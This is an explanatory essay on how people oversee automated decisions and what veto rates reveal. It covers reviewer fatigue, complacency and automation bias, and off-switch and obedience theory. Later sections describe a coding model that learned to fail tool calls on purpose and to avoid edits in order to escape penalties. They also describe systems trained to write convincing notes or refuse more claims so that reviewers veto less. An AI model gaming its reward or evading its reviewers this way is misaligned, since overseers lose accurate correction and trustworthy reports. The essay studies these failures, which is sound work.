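She misses the same number of bad decisions in each of the last three rows. If she has raised her threshold, her veto rate falls by nearly three-quarters, but if her judgement has got worse, it hardly changes. This is because most of her vetoes were already of good decisions, and she still makes those vetoes when her judgement gets worse.

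Since 1963, researchers have disagreed about which of these changes causes the vigilance decrement. One paper that year attributed it to a stricter threshold and another to lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate report an early suggestion that thresholds shift in slow tasks and sensitivity fades in fast ones. They add that researchers have recently questioned whether sensitivity contributes much. Hemmerich and colleagues cite two recent studies in which only stricter thresholds and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decline. An officer with 2.4 minutes for each file works slowly by laboratory standards, so the second or third row of the table probably describes her, and in those rows a tired reviewer makes the system look better.

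Her employer can easily check for this. If the queue is in random order, the system's error rate should be the same at nine o'clock as at noon, so a consistent fall in her veto rate over the morning must come from a change in how she reviews. The fall may be gentler than in Mackworth's clock test, because his signals vanished in a moment, while a claim stays on the screen. Watching an automated car for hours is much closer to the clock test.

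### When mistakes become rare

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured it with a task resembling an X-ray search of airport baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found the same pattern with road hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

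As a system improves, its reviewer will therefore miss a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose the claims system makes 1,000 decisions a week, its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the officer misses mistakes at the rates Wolfe measured. At first she vetoes 84 of the 100 bad decisions and lets 16 through. After the improvement she vetoes seven of ten and lets three through. Her vetoes have fallen by 92%, but the mistakes she misses have fallen by only 81%. The improvement is still clearly good, and on these figures the low-prevalence effect alone would not make a falling veto rate badly misleading. The effect matters more when each missed mistake does serious harm.

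The effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of an urban hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much larger percentage of the cancers in their daily work than in that session. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in both cancer screening and baggage checks. Targets are therefore, if anything, too common in the laboratory's 1% condition.

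Boredom may be part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays and tracked how often their minds wandered. They attribute most of the misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If that holds for claims, the officer misses forged receipts more because her mind wanders than because she misjudges them.

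Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed to stop them missing rare targets more often than common ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at, but this didn't help. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't remove the effect. Filming people improved their searching overall, but they still missed rare targets more often. The evidence on having two people search is mixed, and employing a second officer would double the cost.

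Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real targets without making more false reports. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, T and O, students mainly got better at finding whichever kind the researchers planted more often. The feedback wasn't essential. The planted targets seem to work by making people think targets are more common.

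That is useful to an insurer but complicates its measurements. If the insurer plants duplicate receipts among the real claims, the officer will probably find more real duplicates but few extra forgeries. The insurer will also be measuring her catch rate while she is seeing more mistakes than usual. If the system makes ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the insurer adds 50 more in the same week, bad decisions rise from 1% to nearly 6% of what she reads. Evans and colleagues spread their 50 cancers over nine months to avoid this. An insurer that did the same would get a more realistic catch rate but would have to wait most of a year for it.

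### Complacency

Reviewers who supervise a machine have a further reason not to check for mistakes, since the machine is already checking. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) used a simple flight simulation to test how this affects people. Twenty-four adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the aircraft's fuel, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any fault it detected. The researchers told the participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

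There were 16 faults in every ten-minute period. For some participants the computer caught the same number in every period, either 14 or nine. For the others it alternated between 14 and nine from one period to the next. Both groups at first caught a similar share of the faults the computer missed, but from the second period onwards, people with the steady computer caught significantly fewer. The group with the changing computer was soon catching more than 80%, while the other group's rate stayed low.

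The computer's level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven faults in every ten minutes were no more watchful than people whose computer missed two. So even a poor system can make its reviewer less watchful if its performance is consistent. Near the end, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring for 20 minutes to simulate a complete failure. People who had worked with the steady computer then improved, but they never caught up with the others.

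Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported this work and a second experiment, with 40 people across the two, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In the second, people who only had to watch the gauges caught the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise concluded that complacency arises when a person's other tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

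That shouldn't reassure the insurer much. It adopted veto mode to save the officer's time, so it will presumably give her other work, such as answering appeals or training new staff. The decisions will then be in another window, and the payments will go out at five even if she doesn't open it.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how well people catch a bad proposal during ordinary computer work. Claude Code can run commands on a user's machine, and in its manual setting it asks permission first. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

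Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who met the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Suppose the claims officer's catch rate declined in the same way, the system's error rate stayed at 4%, and she never vetoed a good decision. The veto rate would then equal the error rate times the catch rate, so it would fall from 0.68% (0.04 × 0.17) to 0.20% (0.04 × 0.05). That is a drop of about 70%, although the system was no better. Out of every 1,000 decisions, she would let through 38 bad ones instead of about 33.

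Her real catch rate is probably higher than the testers'. They worked in a test environment, so a disaster would not have hurt them, and they had no reason to care about the code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in an announcement that most of its paying users would now get "auto mode" by default. This mode replaces most requests for permission with an automated check, and a low human score made the change easier to defend. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated.

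The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who reach 50 requests may include more people who click "yes" without reading, so some of the gap may reflect who they were rather than how long they had worked.

Even so, 86% is a very high miss rate for a clearly dangerous command. Wolfe's volunteers missed only 30% of hidden targets that appeared in one image in a hundred. But they knew what they were looking for, whereas the testers were trying to finish a programming task and the requests interrupted them. The officer is somewhere between the two, because reviewing claims is her job but nobody has told her which mistake to look for.

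### What users refuse

Claude Code's real users refuse 3% of single actions, and on Anthropic's own figures they must do so mainly for reasons other than danger, perhaps because they want the job done differently. If they caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and refused nothing else, 22% of all commands would have to be dangerous (0.03 / 0.136), but Anthropic believes that most are safe and routine. The refusal rate therefore doesn't show how often users catch dangerous commands, and it could fall to 2% or rise to 4% without any change in the number of dangerous commands.

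The same users may refuse 39% of plans partly because of the kind of question a plan poses. It is about what the user wants, is written in ordinary language and comes at a natural pause in the work, whereas a command is one more line of code among dozens. In the talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, Lee (2026), a software engineer at the language-learning company Duolingo, argues that programmers stop thinking both when an assistant asks about every file and when it hands over one enormous set of changes. In the first case they click "yes" repeatedly, and in the second they approve the changes and inspect them later.

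The log misses mistakes that people notice after they approve something. If a programmer accepts a change and deletes it ten minutes later, the log still counts it as approved. Lee recommends recording the difference between what the system proposed and what the person finally kept. The insurer could do the same by linking each payment to any later correction, so that a claim the officer approved on Tuesday and reopened on Thursday no longer counts as one she was happy with.

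Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used a setting that skips permission requests or told the assistant not to ask again about a whole class of commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests disabled. The 3% refusal rate counts only the requests that users still receive, so it leaves out every action taken without one.

### Accepting a false alarm

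An attentive reviewer may look at the evidence and still accept the machine's wrong answer, which psychologists call automation bias. Lee cites a Wharton study in which people answered reasoning questions with an AI assistant available. Compared with working without help, their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they accepted its answer about 80% of the time.

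The team behind the Duolingo English Test looked for the same tendency in experienced staff and published the results in October 2025 as *When Machines Mislead*. Applicants take the test at home, and universities use the scores for admission. Software checks for signs of cheating, and trained proctors later review the recording and the software's alerts. One alert is for copy-typing, in which an applicant types out a text they are reading instead of composing an answer. The software detects this from the rhythm of the keystrokes.

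The researchers took old sessions in which nobody had cheated and the software had raised no alert. They added fake copy-typing alerts pointing to particular moments in the recording, and put the sessions into the proctors' normal workload. The proctors accepted half of the fake alerts, although they consistently scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks. A proctor can defer to the software and still score well on such checks if few of the test cases contain a false alert.

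The team then rewrote the instructions but left the software and the screen unchanged. They told proctors that an alert was only preliminary, that the decision was the proctor's, and that upholding an alert required independent evidence from the video. Proctors now rejected 71% of fabricated alerts, up from 50%, but they also rejected 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9%.

Whether the new instructions are an improvement depends on what share of alerts are false. They make proctors 21 percentage points less likely to accept a false alert, but 4 points more likely to reject a genuine one. The total number of mistakes stays about the same if 16% of alerts are false (0.21 × 0.16 ≈ 0.04 × 0.84), and rises if fewer are. Duolingo might still prefer the new instructions, since an honest applicant can lose a university place or a visa over a false accusation.

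Lee puts the detector's false-positive rate at 1% of honest sessions, which is different from the share of alerts that are false. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants copy-type and the software catches them all. It would also flag 98 of the 9,800 honest applicants, so about a third of its alerts would be false, well above the break-even point. The rewritten instructions would then raise the proctors' veto rate from about 23% to 32%, and someone who judged the software by that rate would think it had got worse.

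The 21-point gain is uncertain because the team ran the two versions one after the other instead of randomly assigning proctors to them. Real false alarms may also be harder to reject than the fabricated ones, since something unusual in the typing must have set them off. But the result is encouraging compared with Mackworth's, where urging people to be attentive didn't help. The Duolingo team asked proctors for specific evidence that they could not supply without watching the video.

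The insurer could ask for something similar. The officer could enter the date of the injury or the hour the suitcase arrived, instead of pressing a button marked "approve", and the system could compare her answer with the figure it used. She should have to enter this whether or not she objects, because Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula would predict fewer vetoes if only vetoing required the extra effort.

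### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code may use their attention better by interrupting the assistant as it works than by reading every request. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the assistant act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%. Yet the more experienced users also interrupt the assistant more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the assistant starts until it stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

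If users became complacent as they got used to the assistant, they should interrupt it less, but these users interrupted it more. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the assistant work and interrupt when something goes wrong. In effect, experienced users have moved from approval mode to veto mode while still watching the work.

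Reading only the riskiest claims could catch more mistakes. Suppose 50 of the system's 1,000 decisions are wrong and the officer, at 2.4 minutes a claim, catches 15% of them, about seven or eight. If she reads only the 200 riskiest claims, she has 12 minutes for each. If those claims include 30 of the mistakes and she catches 60% of them, she stops 18. She misses the 20 mistakes in the claims she doesn't read, but she still catches more than twice as many as before. Her veto rate across all 1,000 decisions rises from about 0.75% to 1.8%, though the system hasn't changed.

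The data don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes, because Anthropic counted interruptions, not the mistakes users let through. Many users also interrupted for reasons other than a bad decision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Claude, the model behind the assistant, sorted the interruptions into these groups.

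Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. These users are unusual, too. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who found the assistant hard to supervise may have quit long before reaching 750.

Other figures from the same research fit less well with the idea that people watch most closely where it matters. Among customers who build their own products on its models, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a person when they didn't. Anthropic points out that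 approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which may be true, but it means the longest chains of decisions get the least supervision.

Claude Code makes up for some of the missing caution by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. When a system asks before taking a doubtful step, its reviewer has less to veto, so some low veto rates may reflect good questions. The insurer would need to count the claims its system settled alone separately from those on which it consulted the officer.

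Anthropic's staff provide the best example of interventions falling for a good reason. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session in their use of Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the assistant's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Inattention alone would not explain the rise in success.

The evidence would be stronger if a person had judged whether the tasks succeeded. Claude judged both that and each task's difficulty, and a model may overlook the same faults in a finished program that it overlooked while writing it. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the average number of interventions covers all sessions. Programmers can at least run the code to see whether it works, but Anthropic warns that agents may be harder to supervise in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.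 To check a medical claim, somebody has to send for the hospital records and read them to learn whether the physiotherapy was for the new injury or the old one.

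## Reviewers who veto good decisions

Besides missing some of the system's mistakes, the claims officer sometimes stops a payment that should have gone out. She may have misread a date, still be annoyed about a forgery that got past her, or dislike having software do her job. Other times she is right to stop a payment, for example because she phoned the airline and learned that the flight landed on time. The log records the same veto in each case, so someone has to find out how the decisions turned out to tell good vetoes from bad ones.

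### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, did this for 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service work similar to data entry. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they wanted. The companies wanted people who would stay, because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. Introducing the test made people stay about a quarter longer.

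The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. On average, recruiters made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Those who made exceptions most often ended up with worse workers, the opposite of what we would expect if recruiters overruled the test only when they knew better. A recruiter whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even compared with colleagues at the same location.

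To check whether those recruiters had happened to see weak green applicants, Hoffman and colleagues followed applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month and hired later. Those passed over for a red applicant stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference small enough to be chance. Making exceptions didn't bring in noticeably faster workers either, at least among the quarter of hires whose output the companies measured.

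The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down looks as though she ignored the test. The pattern held when the researchers kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation. They also caution that some managers may have useful private information, and that judgement may be worth more in complex jobs.

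### Judges who overruled a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) could learn more about individual judges. They studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

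A judge might overrule the algorithm simply because she is stricter, which isn't evidence of her skill. To hold strictness constant, the researchers compared judges with a rule that released the same share of defendants. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. This raised the selective-labels problem again, because judges had jailed some of those low-scoring defendants. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could look at how misconduct changed as judges released more of the defendants below a given score, and extend the trend to a judge who released all of them.

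On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

The six or so good judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for similar-looking defendants, so no one could have identified them from override rates alone. They were no more experienced than the other judges, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

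The better judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted more to recent shocks. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. Angelova and colleagues mention the local football team's latest result as another influence that gives no information about a defendant.

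They also built a model of each group's decisions from the information the algorithm used. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as the psychologists in Goldberg's study had. The better judges did better than theirs, which suggests that their departures from the model reflected knowledge it lacked, while the weaker judges' departures were noise.

One objection is that judges may have aims other than preventing misconduct. In this city the law allows only that aim, and the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. Other aims are harder to rule out in most jobs.

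### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the clearest case for overruling a formula. In his example, recounted in the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't include the broken leg, so the clinician should ignore its prediction. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have a fact as clear as that. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes his later preface, in which Meehl counted 136 studies comparing clinicians' judgement with formulas and found that the clinicians did better in no more than 5%.

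The fact has to be so clear because the system is usually right. If it gets 5% of claims wrong, the odds that it is wrong about a given claim are 1 to 19. If a wrong refusal is as bad as a wrong payment, the officer should veto only on evidence that is more than 19 times as common among the system's mistakes as among its correct decisions. The airline's confirmation that the flight landed on time might be 500 times as common among the mistakes, which would make the system 96% likely to be wrong. An evasive tone in the traveller's letter might be only three times as common. That would raise the chance of a mistake from 5% to 14%, so if she vetoed on tone alone, she would be wrong about six times out of seven.

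A veto also requires stronger evidence as the system improves. Once the system is wrong on only 1% of claims, the ratio has to exceed 99. If an officer keeps acting on the same hunches, a growing share of her vetoes will be wrong.

In practice, people do notice decisive facts that a model misses. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the predicted risk that the child would be removed from home was high enough, the software flagged the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which made some of the scores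 wrong.

The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. When the score shown was 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigations supported these decisions, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

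Workers did less well at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases flagged as mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all cases flagged as mandatory. They may also have been right to overrule some of the correct flags, because a worker is supposed to consider more than the score. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so the study shows that workers noticed a fault in the inputs, which is easier than noticing that a properly calculated score is wrong about a child.

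De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers managed this because they had listened to the call and could still open the original records. The bail judges usually decided from a short report, before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. That difference may account for much of the gap between the two studies. People seem much better at noticing that a working model lacks information they can see than at improving on it with the information it already has.

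The call workers had also learned the job before the score existed, and the researchers wonder whether later recruits would do as well. The insurer should ask the same about whoever replaces its officer, who decided claims unaided for years. Her replacement may see the system's answer on the screen from the start.

### Dislike of algorithms

Some vetoes have little to do with the case. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. People who hadn't seen the algorithm perform mostly chose it, so the aversion came from seeing it make mistakes.

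The claims officer sees the system's mistakes every week, and one absurd refusal could lead her to veto a dozen sound decisions that resemble it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested a remedy: letting people change an algorithm's forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict how real students had scored on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and 73% did when they could overrule half of the forecasts entirely. Those who could make changes also forecast more accurately, because more of them relied on the model.

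The size of the permitted change had little effect on whether people chose the model. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, 71% when they could move them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could move them by up to 2. Those who chose the model under the 2-percentile limit moved its forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. They seem to have cared more about having some control over the forecasts than about changing them.

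The insurer could try this by letting the officer change a payment by up to €20 instead of only allowing or stopping it. She might then veto less, which would be an improvement if the vetoes she gave up were mistaken. But her small changes might not improve the payments, since earlier research cited in the same paper found that people's adjustments to a model's forecasts often make them worse.

People are not always averse to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters. Researchers have mostly found over-reliance in tasks with an answer that somebody could look up, such as diagnosing a fault in a cockpit, and aversion in tasks that involve predicting how people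 will behave, which any model will sometimes get wrong. Checking whether a suitcase arrived late is more like diagnosing the fault, while judging whether a traveller is lying is more like predicting behaviour.

Fear of blame may also affect vetoes. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which only some bail cases came with an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. That fits the idea that judges who follow the algorithm get less blame if a release goes wrong. Similarly, an officer reviewing payments might let a doubtful one through because the system proposed it, but veto it if her manager held her personally responsible for every fraud.

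### How far a system should defer

If vetoes can be wrong, a system that wants the best outcome for its owner might do better to ignore some of them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when. A robot wants to do whatever is most valuable to a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If *U* is the value of the action to the person and *π*(*U*) is the probability that she lets it go ahead, the robot's gain from waiting is

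Δ = E[*π*(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E is the average over everything possible under the robot's beliefs. The first term is the expected value if the person decides. The second is the expected value of the better option between acting at once and switching off, where switching off is worth zero.

Suppose that paying a valid medical bill gains the insurer 100 points, paying an invalid one loses 300, and refusing either scores 0. The system estimates a 20% chance that a bill is invalid. If it pays without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 points. If it lets the officer decide, and she stops 60% of invalid bills and 10% of valid ones, the valid bills she lets through add 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 points and the invalid ones subtract 0.2 × 0.4 × 300 = 24, for an expected value of 48 points.

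| Chance that the bill is invalid | Invalid bills she stops | Valid bills she stops | Points if the system pays at once | Points if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 20 | 80 |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 20 | 48 |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 20 | 8 |
| 2% | 60% | 10% | 92 | 86 |

Deferring to a perfect reviewer never hurts, because she stops only harmful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. But a careless reviewer can make deferring worse than not asking. The last row has the same officer as the second, but the system has much less to learn from her, and her mistaken vetoes do more harm than her correct ones prevent. With these numbers, consulting her is no longer worthwhile once the chance of an invalid bill falls below about 5%.

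A robot that is certain what the person wants has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds something similar when the robot must estimate the person's preferences from what she communicates. If she is less than fully rational, the robot will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Ignoring the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't be able to switch the car off.

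All this depends on the system's estimates being accurate. If it estimates a 2% chance that a bill is invalid when the true chance is 20%, it will pay without asking and earn 20 points instead of the 48 it could have earned. Making it uncertain about everything would not solve the problem, because it would then be of little use.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to learn what a person wants from her orders. She knows her own preferences but sometimes gives a bad order, though less often when more is at stake. The paper proves that a robot that acts on the best possible estimate of her preferences, based on all her past orders, will do at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if she never makes a mistake. As the robot learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only her good orders.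 The more erratic she is, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

The proof assumes that the robot's model correctly lists the things she might care about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of these things disobeyed more than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant things to the model did much less damage. The robot became more obedient and still eventually gained as much as it could.

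Suppose the system estimates that only 2% of delay claims are invalid, and that the officer stops 60% of invalid claims and 10% of valid ones. When she vetoes a payment, the system calculates an 11% chance that the claim is invalid and still rates paying as the best decision. But she vetoes delay claims only after phoning the airline, and she stops only one valid claim in 1,000, so the true chance that the claim is invalid is 92%. The file has no place to record the phone call, so her best vetoes look like random mistakes. If the system paid anyway, it would probably never get evidence of its mistake, because the traveller would have no reason to report it.

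Milli and colleagues propose a partial safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each makes sense under any preferences it can represent. If too many don't, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, designers should err on the side of obedience.

### Vetoes as training data

Even if the insurer's software forces the system to accept every veto, an engineer can make the same mistake in training. An engineer who gives the officer's vetoes less weight because they seem unreliable may discount the ones based on what she learned by phone as well as the ones caused by her bad moods. But if the engineer trusts every veto, the system will also learn from those caused by her moods.

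How far to trust a veto depends on the system's error rate. In the earlier example, the system got 5% of claims wrong and three-quarters of the officer's vetoes were right. If the error rate falls to 0.5% and she still catches 60% of mistakes and vetoes 1% of good decisions, only 23% of her vetoes will be right. Below an error rate of about 1.6%, most of her vetoes are wrong, and an engineer who treats each one as a corrected answer will add more errors to the training data than he removes. Training on her vetoes could therefore improve the system at first but make it worse once its error rate is low.

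A second opinion helps a great deal. At the 0.5% error rate, the officer vetoes about 13 of 1,000 claims a week, and a colleague could decide those 13 again without knowing about the vetoes. If the colleague is equally reliable and makes unrelated mistakes, a claim that both would refuse is 95% likely to be invalid. The colleague would confirm only 60% of the correct vetoes, so an auditor should look at the claims on which the two disagree. A second opinion also works less well if both officers distrust handwritten receipts.

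An insurer with several officers should record who made each veto, because pooling the vetoes would mix a few people's knowledge with everyone else's noise. Learning whose vetoes to trust will take time. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge, and their estimates of each judge's performance were still generally too imprecise to be reliable.

Judging reviewers' reasons may be quicker than judging the reviewers. A veto with the reason "airline says flight landed on time" is more useful than one with "looks suspicious", because somebody can check it. If the same kind of fact keeps appearing in vetoes that prove correct, the engineer should add it to the file. The system could then look up the landing time before it proposes to pay.

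## Systems trained to avoid vetoes

An engineer can also make fewer vetoes the goal of training, as RLIF does by penalising the system for each one.

This casts doubt on two premises of the manager's argument for the handover. The officer may no longer veto most of the bad decisions, because training favours whatever she lets through. A system that has adapted to her vetoes may also act differently once she can't veto anything.

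### Three ways to halve the vetoes

Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions a week and 50 are wrong, all of them payments of invalid claims. The officer vetoes 30 of these payments and no other decisions. Training then reduces her weekly vetoes to 15. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| What changed | Wrong payments | Wrong refusals | Vetoes | Wrong decisions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
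| Nothing yet | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| The system decides better | 25 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| It explains its payments more convincingly | 50 | 0 | 15 | 35 |
| It refuses more claims, and she never checks refusals | 25 | 50 | 15 | 60 |

In the third row, the system attaches a short note to each payment, and training favours the notes that drew fewer vetoes. Some of these notes point the officer to the right receipt, but others only sound thorough, and her catch rate drops from 60% to 30%.

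In the last row, the 50 invalid claims look much like 100 valid ones. The system starts refusing half of these 150 claims, which stops 25 wrong payments and creates 50 wrong refusals. The penalty is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't steer training towards better decisions. Penalising vetoes can therefore add wrong refusals, which she never catches.

A system can also receive fewer refusals by choosing its cases. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they trained it on users' responses. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

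0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by staying silent whenever *p* is below 25%. The new version makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users with the same amount of work would accept about as many suggestions as before. If they used to accept 25 out of 100, they would now accept about 25 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Most of the gain comes from showing users fewer bad suggestions. This helps a programmer, who loses little when the model stays silent, but if a system stays silent on a difficult insurance claim, somebody still has to decide it.

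Composer is Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. They had also been leaving failed attempts to use a tool out of the training data, and Composer learned to produce such failures on tasks where it was likely to do badly.

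Training on users' responses still improved Composer. Its edits survived in the user's code 2.28% more often than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and his co-authors argue that people with work to do are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each exploit soon becomes a bug report. This is plausible for code, which the user will run, but less so for a wrongly refused claim that the officer never opens.

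### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, and it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 points on average, less than sorting a box, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. That would end the interruptions, but the robot would also abandon the more important job. Some learning methods can be interrupted without developing this kind of bias.

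Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. The insurer needs something close to this, because such a system would have the same policy before and after the handover.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns from each step. Many agents keep a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After an action that earns *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, the agent moves the score towards a target. Two common methods use different targets:

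Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

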